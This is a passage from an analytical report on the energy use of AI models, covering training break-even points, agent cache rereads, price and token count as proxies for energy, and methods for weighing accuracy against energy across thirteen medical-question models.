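Longer reasoning was most worth its energy where the model did badly with little reasoning but could do much better with more. Qwen3-8B could answer most of the science questions correctly with little reasoning, so nearly all the extra reasoning on that test went into questions it would have got right anyway. Most of the mathematics was too hard for the Llama model, and the extra steps seldom led to a right answer. Whether longer reasoning helps on a given test can therefore depend on the model. The token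 limits here are far below the tens of thousands of tokens that current models may write, so the pattern is more useful than the exact figures.

Questions beyond a model's ability are especially wasteful because the model tends to keep reasoning. Jin and colleagues found that reasoning models wrote longer answers when they were wrong, often because they looped or tried one approach after another. *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) also reports that wrong answers systematically take more computation than right ones. Jin and colleagues suggest stopping answers at about 13,000 tokens, because nearly all the right answers in their tests had finished by then. Yang and Armour's newer models still gained many points beyond 32,000 tokens, so a sensible limit has to come from testing the specific model.

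Long reasoning is best used on questions that the model would otherwise get wrong but can solve with more steps. A buyer can identify these questions by running a sample with and without it, with a length limit high enough for most answers to finish, and noting which answers change from wrong to right.

When reasoning improves the answers, its electricity use alone is rarely a reason to avoid it. On the science questions, reasoning would take Qwen3-8B an extra 250 kWh per million questions, which costs about $25, and produce 40,000 more right answers. Reasoning clearly wastes energy on questions where it changes nothing, and a buyer can save that energy without giving up any quality.

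Judging each question's difficulty in advance could save energy, but how much is uncertain. Jin and colleagues calculated that, with perfect judgment, sending each question to the lowest-energy reasoning model able to handle it would save about 14% on coding and 20% on mathematics, compared with sending every question to the largest model. A real system would make mistakes and save less, although one that could also turn reasoning off for easy questions might save more.

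## Whether the training energy of heavy models pays back

The comparisons of reasoning and model size so far count only inference energy. Larger models and reasoning models usually take more energy to train as well, so a full comparison adds a share of the training energy to every output. If T is the training energy, N is the number of outputs over the model's life and e is the inference energy per output:

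energy per output = T ÷ N + e

Training energy and the energy used to generate outputs are equal when N = T ÷ e. Below this break-even number, most of the energy has gone into training, and above it, most has gone into use. A heavy model can recover its training energy only by using less energy per output than the alternative, not by passing the break-even number. Otherwise, its better output has to justify the extra energy.

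### Break-even for the speech models

For the smallest WaveFlow version, Douwes and colleagues measured 407.7 kWh in training and 1.349 Wh for every 100 seconds of speech:

407,700 Wh ÷ 1.349 Wh ≈ 302,000

The smallest version would have to generate 302,000 clips of 100 seconds, about 8,400 hours of speech, before generation used as much energy as training. The largest version took 1,011.2 kWh to train and uses 3.871 Wh per clip, so it reaches that point sooner, at about 261,000 clips, partly because it trained for only a third as many steps. With the same three million steps, it would need about 784,000 clips.

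| Speech generated in total | Smallest version, energy per 100 s | Largest version, energy per 100 s | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 1,134 Wh | 2,813 Wh | 1,679 Wh |
| 1,000 hours | 12.7 Wh | 32.0 Wh | 19.3 Wh |
| 100,000 hours | 1.5 Wh | 4.2 Wh | 2.7 Wh |

The largest version uses 2.5 to 2.8 times as much energy as the smallest in every row, but the size of the difference varies widely. Training the largest version to read a single ten-hour audiobook would take 603 kWh more than training the smallest, about $60 of electricity, for a gain of 0.17 points in listeners' ratings. If the model generates 100,000 hours of audio, the extra training adds only 0.17 Wh to each clip.

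This calculation matters to someone deciding whether to train a model. For someone choosing between two existing models, the training energy has already been used, and each additional clip adds only inference energy. A person who needs ten hours of speech should therefore use a published model rather than train one. There is still a reason to assign users a share of the training energy, because heavy use of one model encourages developers to train the next.

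### Break-even for language models

The Allen Institute for AI has published the most complete energy accounts for language models. In *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models*, Morrison, Na and colleagues (2025) logged GPU power throughout the training of the institute's OLMo models. Training OLMo 2 7B, which has 7 billion parameters, took 157 MWh. Because they don't run a public service, they simulated one by sending 2,400 real chat prompts to a single H100 chip at different rates. The answers averaged about 200 tokens.

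| Load on the chip | GPU energy per request | Requests until use matches training |
|---|---|---|
| One request per second | 0.149 Wh | 1.05 billion |
| Eight requests per second | 0.020 Wh | 7.7 billion |
| All requests at once | 0.0075 Wh | 20.9 billion |

The number of requests needed to break even varies 20-fold with the load, because a busy chip uses far less energy per request. Breaking even early can therefore be a sign that serving the model wastes energy.

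These figures cover only the final training run. Before it, researchers test settings and data mixtures and abandon runs that fail. Morrison and colleagues counted 813 of these development runs across the whole series. They used 459 MWh, compared with 913 MWh for the final runs. Including the development runs raises the break-even numbers by about half.

The share has since grown. Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, accounted for Olmo 3, a family with 7 and 32 billion parameters. Each size comes in an Instruct version, which answers directly, and a Think version, which reasons first. Building the family took about 12.3 GWh (a gigawatt-hour is a million kWh), including cooling and the rest of the data centre. Their emissions figures imply this split:

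| Stage | Energy |
|---|---|
| Final training runs | 1.9 GWh |
| Development runs | 8.3 GWh |
| Generating synthetic training data | 2.0 GWh |

Counting only the final runs would miss more than five-sixths of the energy. Development grew because modern training has more stages, each of which needs its own experiments. Development took 68.5% of the GPU hours in the main stage, pretraining on a large body of text, and more than 91% in the later stages.

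The paper has no inference figures for Olmo 3, but Chung and colleagues' measurements of Qwen 3 32B, a model of the same size, allow a rough estimate. With the data-centre overhead that Morrison and colleagues assume, a reasoning answer would use about 1.3 Wh and a chat answer about 0.055 Wh. The final training of the 32-billion-parameter Think version would then have used as much energy as about 1.3 billion reasoning answers, and that of the Instruct version as much as about 28 billion chat answers. Training is a smaller share of the total when answers are long because each answer uses more energy.

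### Break-even for the largest services

The training energy of the leading closed models has to be estimated. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. By this rule, pretraining the larger Olmo 3 model on six trillion tokens took about 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations, and it used 1.4 GWh. *What you need to know about AI energy use*, Ostrovsky's overview for the research group Epoch AI, puts recent leading models at around 10²⁶ operations. At Olmo 3's efficiency, training one would take about 120 GWh.

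Ostrovsky also writes that the final training run of Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI, used as much energy as a town of 4,000 Americans uses in a year. The comparison probably covers all their energy use, including fuel, which comes to roughly 300 GWh. Their household electricity would be about 18 GWh, too little for a run of this size.

Suppose a service built on a model that took 10²⁶ operations to train answers a billion queries a day at 2.9 Wh each, the mean that Chun and colleagues reported for OpenAI. The table also includes development energy, based on an estimate cited by Morrison and colleagues that final training runs took 10–23% of research computing spending at three major AI companies.

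| What counts as training | Energy | Time until use matches it | Added to each query over one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final run | 120 GWh | 6 weeks | 0.3 Wh |
| Final run and experiments, low estimate | 520 GWh | 6 months | 1.4 Wh |
| Final run and experiments, high estimate | 1,200 GWh | 14 months | 3.3 Wh |

At this scale, the final training run adds little energy per query, but counting experiments could more than double the total. The upper estimate is probably too high for a single model, because some of the research also benefits later models. Brookings' *Global energy demands within the AI regulatory landscape* cites estimates that inference takes as much as 80–90% of AI computing power. If energy is split the same way, training adds 11% to 25% to inference energy, or 0.3 to 0.7 Wh per query here.

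Ostrovsky puts the energy for a 100-word message to a free chatbot at 0.6 Wh, including a share of the development energy. OpenAI's median of 0.33 Wh leaves out training. The two figures cover different queries and use different methods, so the difference between them is not an estimate of the development share.

### When heavier training saves energy later

A model can take more energy to train and still use less overall, if it is cheaper to run. Model a, with the heavier training, pays back against model b after this many outputs:

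N = (T_a − T_b) ÷ (e_b − e_a)

In 2022, research on scaling suggested that a developer with a lot of data should train a larger model, because a small one gains less and less from additional text. Developers have since trained small models on far more text than that research recommended, because small models are cheaper to run. For example, Morrison and colleagues note in their 2025 study that Meta went from 2 trillion training tokens for Llama 2 to 15 trillion for Llama 3.

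Training Llama 3.1 8B produced 420 tonnes of CO₂, compared with 62 tonnes for the older Llama 2 13B. Running the 2,400 test prompts on a fully loaded chip produced 3.7 grams with the newer model and 11.3 grams with the older one. The newer model's lower emissions in use therefore offset its extra training emissions after about 113 billion requests, or some 24 trillion tokens of output. A provider generating 200 billion tokens a day would reach that volume in four months, while a small company never would. The result is approximate because Meta's emissions figures for the two models use different assumptions about the power grid.

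Distilled video models should recover their training energy much sooner. In Munir and colleagues' tests, TurboDiffusion used about 108 Wh less per clip than the large Wan 2.1 model. Even if distillation took 10 MWh, the savings would offset it after about 93,000 clips.

The saving is based on people making the same number of requests either way. Morrison and colleagues warn of Jevons' paradox, in which greater efficiency makes something cheaper, so people use more of it. If a model that needs a third of the energy per request receives more than three times as many requests, total inference energy rises.

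### Dividing the energy among related models

Developers rarely train each model from nothing. The 32-billion Olmo 3 models share a base that took 1,515 MWh. Further training took 98 MWh for the Think version and 6 MWh for the Instruct version. The Think version's extra training used 17 times as much energy as the Instruct version's, mostly because the model practised by writing long answers, averaging over 10,000 tokens, many times over. The total for Think is nevertheless only 6% higher if each version carries the whole base. Other ways of dividing the base give very different answers:

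| Rule | Think | Instruct | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count only the extra training | 98 MWh | 6 MWh | 104 MWh |
| Count the whole base for each | 1,613 MWh | 1,520 MWh | 3,133 MWh |
| Split the base equally | 856 MWh | 763 MWh | 1,619 MWh |
| Split the base by number of answers | 250 MWh | 1,369 MWh | 1,619 MWh |
| Split the base by inference energy | 1,188 MWh | 431 MWh | 1,619 MWh |

The last two rows assume that one answer in ten comes from the Think version, and that a reasoning answer uses 23 times as much energy as a chat answer, as Chung and colleagues' Qwen figures suggest. The true total is 1,619 MWh. Counting the base model's training energy for each version counts it twice, and counting only the extra training leaves it out.

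Counting only the extra training is right for a developer who already has the base model and is deciding whether to add a reasoning version. For a public footprint, splitting the base model's training energy by use is fairer than splitting it equally, because a version that few people use is then assigned little of it. It is harder to decide whether to measure use by answers or by inference energy. Splitting by answers treats a short chat reply and a long proof as the same amount of service, while splitting by inference energy assigns more of the base model's training energy to whichever version is less efficient.

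A related problem arises when a heavy model writes the training examples for a small one. The small model's energy per output is then:

(T_small + G + s × T_large) ÷ N + e_small

G is the energy used to write the examples, and s is the share of the large model's training energy that should be attributed to the small one. G alone can be large. For Olmo 3, writing synthetic data took slightly more energy than all the final training runs combined. Morrison and colleagues give no figure for the energy used to train the models that wrote this data.

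Whether the small model pays back often depends on s. Suppose a large model took 100 GWh to train, and a small model takes 0.5 GWh, including generating the examples, and saves 1 Wh per answer. If the examples make up 1% of everything the large model writes, s is 0.01 and the small model pays back after 1.5 billion answers. If the developer built the large model only to teach the small one, s is 1 and payback takes about 100 billion answers.

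Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model a little further for one task, uses much less energy than training the base model. One fine-tuning stage for the smaller Olmo 3 model used 196 kWh to process about 1.7 billion tokens, compared with 315 MWh for training the base. A company with 10 million tokens of its own examples would need about 1.2 kWh, if energy rises in proportion to tokens. If the tuned model replaces one nearly twice its size and does the task equally well, it would save about 0.013 Wh per short request, based on measurements of OLMo 2 7B and 13B on a full chip. It would then recover the energy used to tune it after about 90,000 requests. Trial runs can raise that number a lot. The Olmo 3 developers used 13 GPU hours on trials of this kind of tuning for every GPU hour in the final runs, and at that ratio the model would need over a million requests.

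### Whether better models need heavier training

The five WaveFlow versions got better as their training energy per step rose, but they share one design. Across designs and years, training energy is less closely linked to quality. Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated recent gains in capability. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some among the most capable anywhere, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish also said that outsiders generally overestimate the computing used to train them, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026).

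The word "most" allows exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that the statement is consistent with the very largest Claude models having used more. If they did, the best output may need the heaviest training, even though very good output does not.

Other evidence also suggests that algorithms play a large role in AI progress. *My picture of the present in AI* offers a rough guess that they account for 60% or 80% of overall progress, with the rest coming from more computing and more data. Epoch AI estimates the split between algorithms and computing statistically, by comparing how capable leading models are with how much computing went into them. For closed models, the computing figures are often outside estimates. Overestimating every model by the same factor would hardly change the split, but if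 the estimates have become more inflated over time, the method attributes to computing gains that came from better software.

Algorithms and computing are also hard to separate in principle, because many algorithmic improvements help more as the training run grows. Davidson (2026) illustrates this with invented numbers in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* A mixture-of-experts design might be 1.1 times as efficient as an ordinary one in a run of 10²⁰ operations and 4 times as efficient at 10²⁵. A developer who adopted the design but kept training runs small would get little from it.

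Finding better algorithms also takes energy, and a lighter final training run may come after thousands of experiments. Kaplan's statement therefore weakens the claim that a better model needs a heavier final run, but provides little evidence about the total energy used to develop that model.

Olmo 3's quality gains were spread unevenly across its training energy. Reinforcement learning, the late stage in which a model practises on problems with checkable answers, raised scores by 8 to 13 points on instruction following and 5 to 6 points on complex reasoning. For the 32-billion-parameter Think version, this stage used 98 MWh, about 6% of the model's final training energy. But across the family, reinforcement learning took 17% of all GPU hours, and more than nine-tenths of those went into development experiments.

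### What outsiders cannot check

Developers of closed models generally keep secret how much computing they use for training, for competitive reasons, and McCandlish acknowledged that Anthropic's disclosure hurts it competitively. Training energy also can't be calculated from an upper limit on operations alone, because it depends on the chips and the data centre too.

Kaplan published a curve of Anthropic's pretraining loss in response to a similar curve from OpenAI. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text before its later training, and both curves plot it against time. Plotting it against training energy would directly test whether better models need more energy to pretrain.

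The energy used in experiments is even less visible. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies report how they allocate their computing. These reports would help if they separated final runs from experiments and other companies adopted them. Giving independent evaluators access does not guarantee that the public learns more. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the evaluation group METR, examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. To avoid helping competitors, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

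An outsider with perfect training figures would still need to know N, the number of outputs a model produces before its developer retires it, which can matter as much as the training energy. A model in service for three months needs four times as much daily use to break even as one in service for a year.

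## Whether price or token count can stand in for energy

Almost every provider publishes its prices, and the bill shows how many tokens a model has read and written, but energy figures are much harder to find. Some people think a buyer who compares prices or token counts has already compared energy, because providers pay for electricity and pass on the cost. They conclude that a separate energy column adds nothing.

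Wickham (2026) used this reasoning in *What's the environmental impact of my AI usage?* to estimate the energy behind his own coding work. He calculated that Kimi K3 uses about 0.14 kWh per million tokens on a server with eight NVIDIA chips. He pays $0.69 for those tokens, so the model uses about 0.20 kWh per dollar. He assumed the same ratio for closed models such as Claude and GPT, so the $5,871 he spent in six months came to about 1,200 kWh. Applying Kimi's per-token figure to his roughly 6 billion tokens would give 840 kWh instead. Wickham concedes that his method assumes companies price their models rationally, which is probably not very reasonable.

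One reason to expect price and energy to move together is that both depend on chip time. A model that keeps a chip busy for twice as long takes up twice as much of the provider's hardware time and uses about twice as much electricity. Token count is also linked to energy, since each extra token takes more chip time.

### Token counts

In Yang and Armour's tests, the rank correlation between energy and the number of tokens generated was 0.70 to 0.79, compared with 0.28 to 0.52 for the number of parameters used per token. Much of the link with token count comes from reasoning mode, which raises both tokens and energy. Energy is the token count multiplied by the energy per token. After excluding the top and bottom tenth of configurations, token counts differed 6- to 14-fold on each machine and energy per token differed 3- to 10-fold, and the two were almost unrelated. Among configurations in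 the same mode, energy per token mattered about as much as token count.

Ranking models by token count put 18 to 24% of pairs in the wrong order for energy use. Guessing would get half of them wrong, so token count is a useful but crude guide. It can also miss large differences. Two Google models without reasoning, Gemma-3-12B and Gemma-4-E2B, generated nearly the same number of tokens on the same gaming GPU, but Gemma-3-12B used 23 times as much energy. It uses six times as many parameters for each token. Those parameters also take up about 24 GB of the card's 32 GB of memory, which leaves little room for batching and probably explains much of the remaining difference.

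Errors like these change which models look efficient. Yang and Armour drew Pareto frontiers of quality against energy and of quality against token count, using every number format they had tested. Only 10 of the 25 configurations on the energy frontiers were also on the token frontiers. The token frontiers left out Gemma-4-26B-A4B, which writes many tokens but uses little energy for each, and included a version of Qwen3 235B that writes relatively few tokens but uses about 3 joules for each.

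### Tokens that an agent reads again

Token counts are even harder to interpret for agents, because most of the tokens are text that the model has already processed. In *Re-Reading Is Not Free*, Vartziotis, Peranidze and colleagues (2026) analysed ten weeks of one engineer's work with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The work used nearly a billion tokens, of which 94.8% were cached reads, meaning stored text reused from earlier steps. The agent reread about 260 tokens for every token it wrote.

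Cached text skips the initial processing, but the chip still rereads it for every new token. Vartziotis and colleagues estimated the energy of a typical request, with 804 new tokens, 153,355 cached tokens and 389 tokens of output, in several ways:

| How the estimate treats cached text | Energy per request |
|---|---|
| EcoLogits, which counts only the output | 0.71 Wh |
| Their formula, with cached text free | 0.66 Wh |
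| Their formula, with cached text read from memory | 11.5 Wh |
| Their formula, with cached text processed again | 30.1 Wh |

Over the whole ten weeks, their preferred estimate (the third row) was about 250 kWh, while EcoLogits gave about 10 kWh. Cached reads account for a factor of 6.7 in this 25-fold gap, and the rest comes from other differences between the two methods. The 250 kWh figure is uncertain because the formula was validated only on requests with 500 input tokens and 500 output tokens.

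Two agent sessions can therefore write the same number of tokens but use very different amounts of energy. Over a session, the cached text per step grew 5.3-fold, while the output per step stayed about the same. Starting every task with a fresh context would have cut the estimated energy by about 60%. Token counts can also be incomplete. When the agent passed work to a subagent (a second copy with its own context), the main log recorded a tenth of the subagent's tokens, although correcting this changed the energy estimate by only about 5%.

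### Price

Fowler and colleagues at Vals AI compared prices with estimated energy for the open-weight models in their index. Their main example is DeepSeek V4 Pro, which is nearly 15 times cheaper per output token than Kimi K3 but, they write, has "roughly the same environmental footprint". Their own energy table, which lists two versions of V4 Pro, shows a somewhat larger difference:

| Measure | Kimi K3 compared with DeepSeek V4 Pro |
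|---|---|
| Price per output token | Nearly 15 times as high |
| Cost per task | About 6 times as high |
| Energy for the full run, V4 Pro | 3.7 times as high |
| Energy for the full run, V4 Pro 0813 | 2.0 times as high |

Price puts the two models in the right order for energy use but greatly overstates the difference between them. Inferring energy from token price would give about 115 kWh for V4 Pro's full run, but the estimates are 460 kWh and 869 kWh, four to nearly eight times as much. These estimates leave out the text that the models read, so the true gap could be larger or smaller.

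This is partly because cheaper models often write more. V4 Pro is 15 times cheaper per token but only 6 times cheaper per task, so it must have used more tokens. If its discount was the same on every kind of token, it used about 2.5 times as many.

DeepSeek also charges less per unit of energy. If a task costs a sixth as much but uses between a quarter and a half of the energy, the price per kWh is 1.6 to 3 times lower. Fowler and colleagues point out that providers may sell tokens at steep discounts to win market share. *LLM Inference Should Be Evaluated as Energy-to-Token Production* (2026) adds that list prices reflect differences in quality, speed and caching, and treats comparisons based on them as showing a direction at most. Prices can vary even for the same model. *Token Arena* (Gao, Wang and Yu, 2026) found 19 offers of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, priced from $0.20 to $0.65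 per million tokens.

Price is a poor stand-in for energy mainly because electricity is a small part of the cost. Yang and Armour worked out what it would take for each of four kinds of machine to match the output of one workstation GPU. The chips would cost roughly $24,000 to $34,000 second-hand, and a year of electricity for them would cost $500 to $1,700 at $0.20 per kWh. The chips therefore cost at least 3.5 times as much as four years of electricity, before counting the rest of the server, the building and the staff.

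A provider's price therefore depends much more on what it paid for its chips than on how much power they use. In the same tests, a pair of older A6000 cards used about twice as much energy as the newer workstation GPU for the same work. A company that has paid off its old cards can charge less than a competitor with new ones while using twice the electricity.

Wickham's figures lead to the same conclusion. At $0.10 per kWh, the electricity for a million Kimi K3 tokens costs 1.4 cents, which is 2% of the $0.69 he pays. If the model needed twice as much electricity and the provider passed on the whole increase, the price would rise to about $0.70. Wickham may be right that electricity is the main cost of producing one more token once the chips are in place, but the price also has to cover the chips.

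Pizzini Cavagna and colleagues point out that billing by the token also makes price a less accurate measure of energy, because the price per token stays the same throughout a long answer while the energy per token rises.

### When fewer input tokens mean more energy

Prompt compression uses a small model to delete the less informative words from a prompt before a larger model reads it, in order to save tokens. In *The Compression Paradox in LLM Inference*, Johnson (2026) tested it with 28,421 calls to commercial models and reported detailed results for OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-Chat on coding, mathematics and knowledge questions.

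When compression left only 30% of the prompt, DeepSeek-Chat's average answer grew from 21 tokens to 798, and its estimated energy use rose by 2,140%. GPT-4o-mini's energy use changed by between −26% and +22%, depending on the degree of compression. The share of correct answers also fell, from 26% to 1.5%, even when 70% of the prompt remained.

Anyone who counted only input tokens would have expected a saving. The increase in the length of DeepSeek-Chat's answers is the most reliable finding because it was measured by counting tokens and does not depend on an energy estimate.

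Johnson also writes that DeepSeek-Chat was the better choice on cost, because of its low price per token, and GPT-4o-mini on energy. Johnson's results table contradicts the claim about cost. It lists GPT-4o-mini at $0.000019 per query and DeepSeek-Chat at $0.000088, so GPT-4o-mini was better on both, and the comparison is not a case of the cheaper model using more energy.

The energy figures are also weak. Johnson calculated them from token counts and assumed model sizes, with an average error of about 35% when checked against measurements of two open models. The published formula would give at least 12 joules for a 20-token answer, even from a model with one billion parameters, but the table lists 0.0066 joules for GPT-4o-mini. The study is good evidence that fewer input tokens can lead to much longer answers, but poor evidence that the cheapest model is not the one that uses the least energy.

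### Estimating closed models from open ones

A buyer of a closed model knows the price and the token count but cannot measure the energy used. Heatmap's *Which AI Models Use the Most Energy?* (2026) noted in September that no AI company had published how much energy one of its models uses compared with another. That month, Sustainable AI Group released CLEER (Closed-model Latent Energy Estimation Range), a method for estimating closed models' energy use from outside.

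The researchers first ran more than 20 open models, with 20 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters, on known chips. They recorded speed and power over more than 2,400 runs, varying the hardware and batch size. For each closed model, they then estimated a range for energy per token from the measured power of the open models whose performance was closest. Finally, they calibrated the estimates against the few figures that providers have disclosed.

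The weak point is the step from performance to energy. An outsider can time how fast a closed model writes but cannot see how many other requests share the chip:

energy per token = power ÷ (requests running together × tokens per second for each)

Suppose two servers each draw 8,000 watts and generate 50 tokens per second for each user. If one serves 100 users at once and the other serves 25, the first uses 1.6 joules per token and the second uses 6.4, but users see the same speed on both. Testing open models at many batch sizes shows how wide the range is, but not which batch size a company uses. Calibrating against disclosed figures helps only a little, because those figures cover whole services rather than single models.

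Google's Gemini models need a separate method because they run on Google's own chips, whose energy use outsiders cannot measure. The researchers start from Google's published energy figure and adjust it for each model's speed, so their estimates are not an independent check on that figure.

Sustainable AI Group's dashboard also has every model read and write the same number of tokens. This isolates energy per token but hides the extra energy a model uses when it writes longer answers, which were one of the main reasons price was misleading in the Vals AI comparison. Saporiti (2026), in *Uno studio ha stimato i consumi e le emissioni dell'intelligenza artificiale*, stressed that the results are estimates and noted that GPT-6 and Gemini 4, the newest models from OpenAI and Google, were missing.

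Even with these weaknesses, CLEER gives the broadest comparison of price and energy for closed models. In about one in five pairwise comparisons, the cheaper model had the higher estimated energy. That is close to the error rate Yang and Armour found for token counts, although some of these cases may be due to errors in the energy estimates. Estimated energy for the same task differed more than 30-fold between models, and the providers' more capable models used nearly four times as much on average as their lighter ones. Such large differences are more likely than small ones to be real despite the uncertainty about batch size.

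*The Real Cost of Context* (2026) describes a similar approach, which matches the time a commercial model takes to that of a model on a local machine, then applies the local machine's measured power. The estimate is accurate only if the provider's hardware draws power in a similar way.

### Joules per correct answer

Token Arena goes a step further by combining an energy estimate with accuracy. Its unit is not a model but an offer, meaning a model as one provider runs it with particular settings. Gao and colleagues tested 78 offers from 33 providers and calculated:

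joules per correct answer = joules per token × tokens per answer ÷ share of correct answers

Unlike CLEER's dashboard, this counts the extra tokens of a model that writes at length. Since nobody outside can read the providers' power meters, Gao and colleagues estimate the joules per token:

joules per token = rated chip power × utilisation × data-centre overhead ÷ tokens per second

The energy estimates are based on the assumption that chips run at 70% of their rated power unless a provider has disclosed a better figure. Among the 19 offers of gpt-oss-120b, the estimated energy per correct answer ranged from 6.2 to 38.4 joules, a 6.2-fold difference. According to the paper, this gap is much larger than any plausible error in the method.

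Gao and colleagues' own worked example casts doubt on that. For a Cerebras chip, their formula gives 6.5 joules per token, because it divides the whole chip's power by the speed of a single stream of text. They then reduce this to 0.18 joules to allow for other users, which assumes about 36 streams at once. At 2,900 tokens per answer and 78% accuracy, that comes to about 670 joules per correct answer. Their headline figure for the same offer is 6.2 joules, less than a hundredth of that, and they attribute the difference to an unspecified adjustment for batch size.

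The 670-joule figure is also closer to measured values. Yang and Armour measured 1.5 Wh, or 5,400 joules, per correct answer for gpt-oss-120b on AIME. AIME problems are hard, but Token Arena's easier questions are unlikely to explain a difference of at least 140-fold from its figures. The ranking depends on the same adjustment, since a wrong guess about the number of users on one kind of chip would shift every offer that runs on it. Estimates from rated power have large errors even when the batch size is known.

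Providers could replace these estimates with measurements. Through AI Energy Score's Submission Portal, a company can run a standard energy test on a closed model in its own data centre and upload the logs without revealing how the model works. The public has to trust the company's logs, and the test handles one request at a time, which uses far more energy per token than a busy service does. Closed and open models would still take the same test, though, and Hugging Face, which hosts the project, suggests that companies use the results as criteria when choosing a supplier.

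## Ways to turn quality and energy into one choice

A buyer with reliable figures for both quality and energy still has to choose one model. There are several ways to do this, and they lead to four different choices when applied to the same 13 language models.

### Thirteen models on medical questions

For *Tug of Watts*, researchers at Bielefeld University and the University of Bologna ran 13 open-weight models on four sets of multiple-choice medical questions. The models have 270 million to 14 billion parameters, and all ran on a single A40 GPU. On three of the sets, the software only checked which option the model gave the highest probability, so the models wrote almost nothing and used very little energy. The largest model used about 0.016 Wh per question, roughly a fifteenth of the 0.24 Wh that Google measured for its median Gemini text prompt.

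The table shows the results for the whole test. The last two columns are calculated from the others.

| Model | Accuracy | Energy | Accuracy points per Wh | Distance from the ideal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 40.7% | 12 Wh | 3.39 | 0.68 |
| Gemma-3-270M | 24.9% | 15 Wh | 1.66 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 60.9% | 22 Wh | 2.77 | 0.32 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 48.7% | 22 Wh | 2.22 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 54.8% | 23 Wh | 2.38 | 0.43 |
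| Gemma-3-1B | 27.3% | 23 Wh | 1.19 | 0.97 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 51.2% | 26 Wh | 1.97 | 0.52 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.6% | 38 Wh | 1.83 | 0.41 |
| Qwen3-4B | 68.6% | 40 Wh | 1.71 | 0.45 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 55.2% | 46 Wh | 1.20 | 0.65 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.1% | 60 Wh | 1.15 | 0.75 |
| Qwen3-8B | 67.1% | 66 Wh | 1.02 | 0.84 |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.7% | 77 Wh | 0.97 | 1.00 |

The energy figures come from CodeCarbon, which took a reading every 15 seconds. The computer drew about 345 watts while the researchers trained the smallest Llama model further. At that power, the 12 Wh run would have lasted about two minutes, long enough for only eight readings, so differences of 1 or 2 Wh mean little.

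Each accuracy figure is the average of nine scores, one for each of six MMLU subjects and one for each of the other three sets. The researchers' margins of about 3 points either way describe a typical single score. The average is about three times as precise, so its standard error is roughly 1 point.

### Seven methods and four answers

Let Q be a model's accuracy and E its energy use. Some methods first rescale both, so that the worst of the 13 models gets 0 and the best gets 1:

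q = (Q − Q_min) ÷ (Q_max − Q_min)

s = (E_max − E) ÷ (E_max − E_min)

| Method | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Best quality alone | Highest Q | Qwen3-14B |
| Pareto frontier | Drop every dominated model | Four models remain |
| Ratio | Highest Q ÷ E | Llama-3.2-1B |
| Weighted sum, equal weights | Highest 0.5 × q + 0.5 × s | Llama-3.2-3B |
| Distance from the ideal | Lowest √((1 − q)² + (1 − s)²) | Llama-3.2-3B |
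| Threshold of 65% | Lowest E with Q of at least 65% | Llama-3.1-8B |
| Money, at 1 cent per mistake | Lowest total cost | Qwen3-14B |

The frontier, the set of models that no other model dominates, is the least controversial of these methods because it does not require deciding how much energy a right answer is worth. It excludes nine of the 13 models, leaving the three Llama models and Qwen3-14B. It does not rank these four, whose accuracy ranges from 41% to 75%.

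Tiny differences can also decide whether a model is on the frontier. With unrounded figures, Qwen3-0.6B is on the frontier because it used about 0.2 Wh less than Llama-3.2-3B, although it scored 12 points lower. Qwen3-4B is off the frontier because Llama-3.1-8B scored 1 point higher and used 2 Wh less, differences that could easily be measurement error. Because of such close cases, *Tug of Watts* recommends a joint score, which combines quality and energy into a single number or grade.

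### Quality divided by energy

The simplest joint score is accuracy divided by energy. Llama-3.2-1B ranks first on this measure, with 3.5 times as many points per Wh as Qwen3-14B, but it gets 59% of the questions wrong. Yang and Armour decided against such a ratio because it can favour models that use little energy and perform poorly. For example, a program that always answers "A" would get about a quarter of four-option questions right with practically no energy, so its ratio would be higher than any real model's.

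The ratio counts a wrong answer only as wasted electricity. This makes sense if a wrong answer does no harm and the user can spot it and try again. Neither is true when someone asks a medical question because they don't know the answer.

Johnson tried to correct the fault by multiplying an efficiency score by the model's pass rate relative to the best model's. For the medical data, this is the same as dividing the square of accuracy by energy, and it moves the choice to Llama-3.2-3B. Other powers are possible too:

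score = Qᵏ ÷ E

Llama-3.2-3B ranks first when the exponent k is between about 1.5 and 4.1, Llama-3.1-8B when k is between 4.1 and about 9.9, and Qwen3-14B when k is higher. The choice of k therefore determines which model ranks first, and there is no obvious reason to prefer one value to another.

### The price hidden in a weight

A weighted sum makes the trade-off easier to see. If w is the weight on accuracy, the score is:

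score = w × q + (1 − w) × s

| Weight on accuracy | Best model |
|---|---|
| Below 0.28 | Llama-3.2-1B |
| 0.28 to 0.58 | Llama-3.2-3B |
| 0.58 to 0.85 | Llama-3.1-8B |
| Above 0.85 | Qwen3-14B |

Any model on the frontier that is not far behind its neighbours can win with the right weight. Equal weights look neutral, but every weight implies a rate of exchange between accuracy and energy:

energy worth spending for one point = w ÷ (1 − w) × (E_max − E_min) ÷ (Q_max − Q_min)

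With equal weights, this comes to 1.3 Wh per percentage point of accuracy. One point is about 49 of the 4,862 questions, so one more right answer counts as much as saving 0.027 Wh, or about 0.0003 cents of electricity at $0.10 per kWh. A hospital that adopted equal weights would in effect accept one more wrong answer to save that much. To value a right answer at even one cent, it would have to give accuracy a weight of 0.9997.

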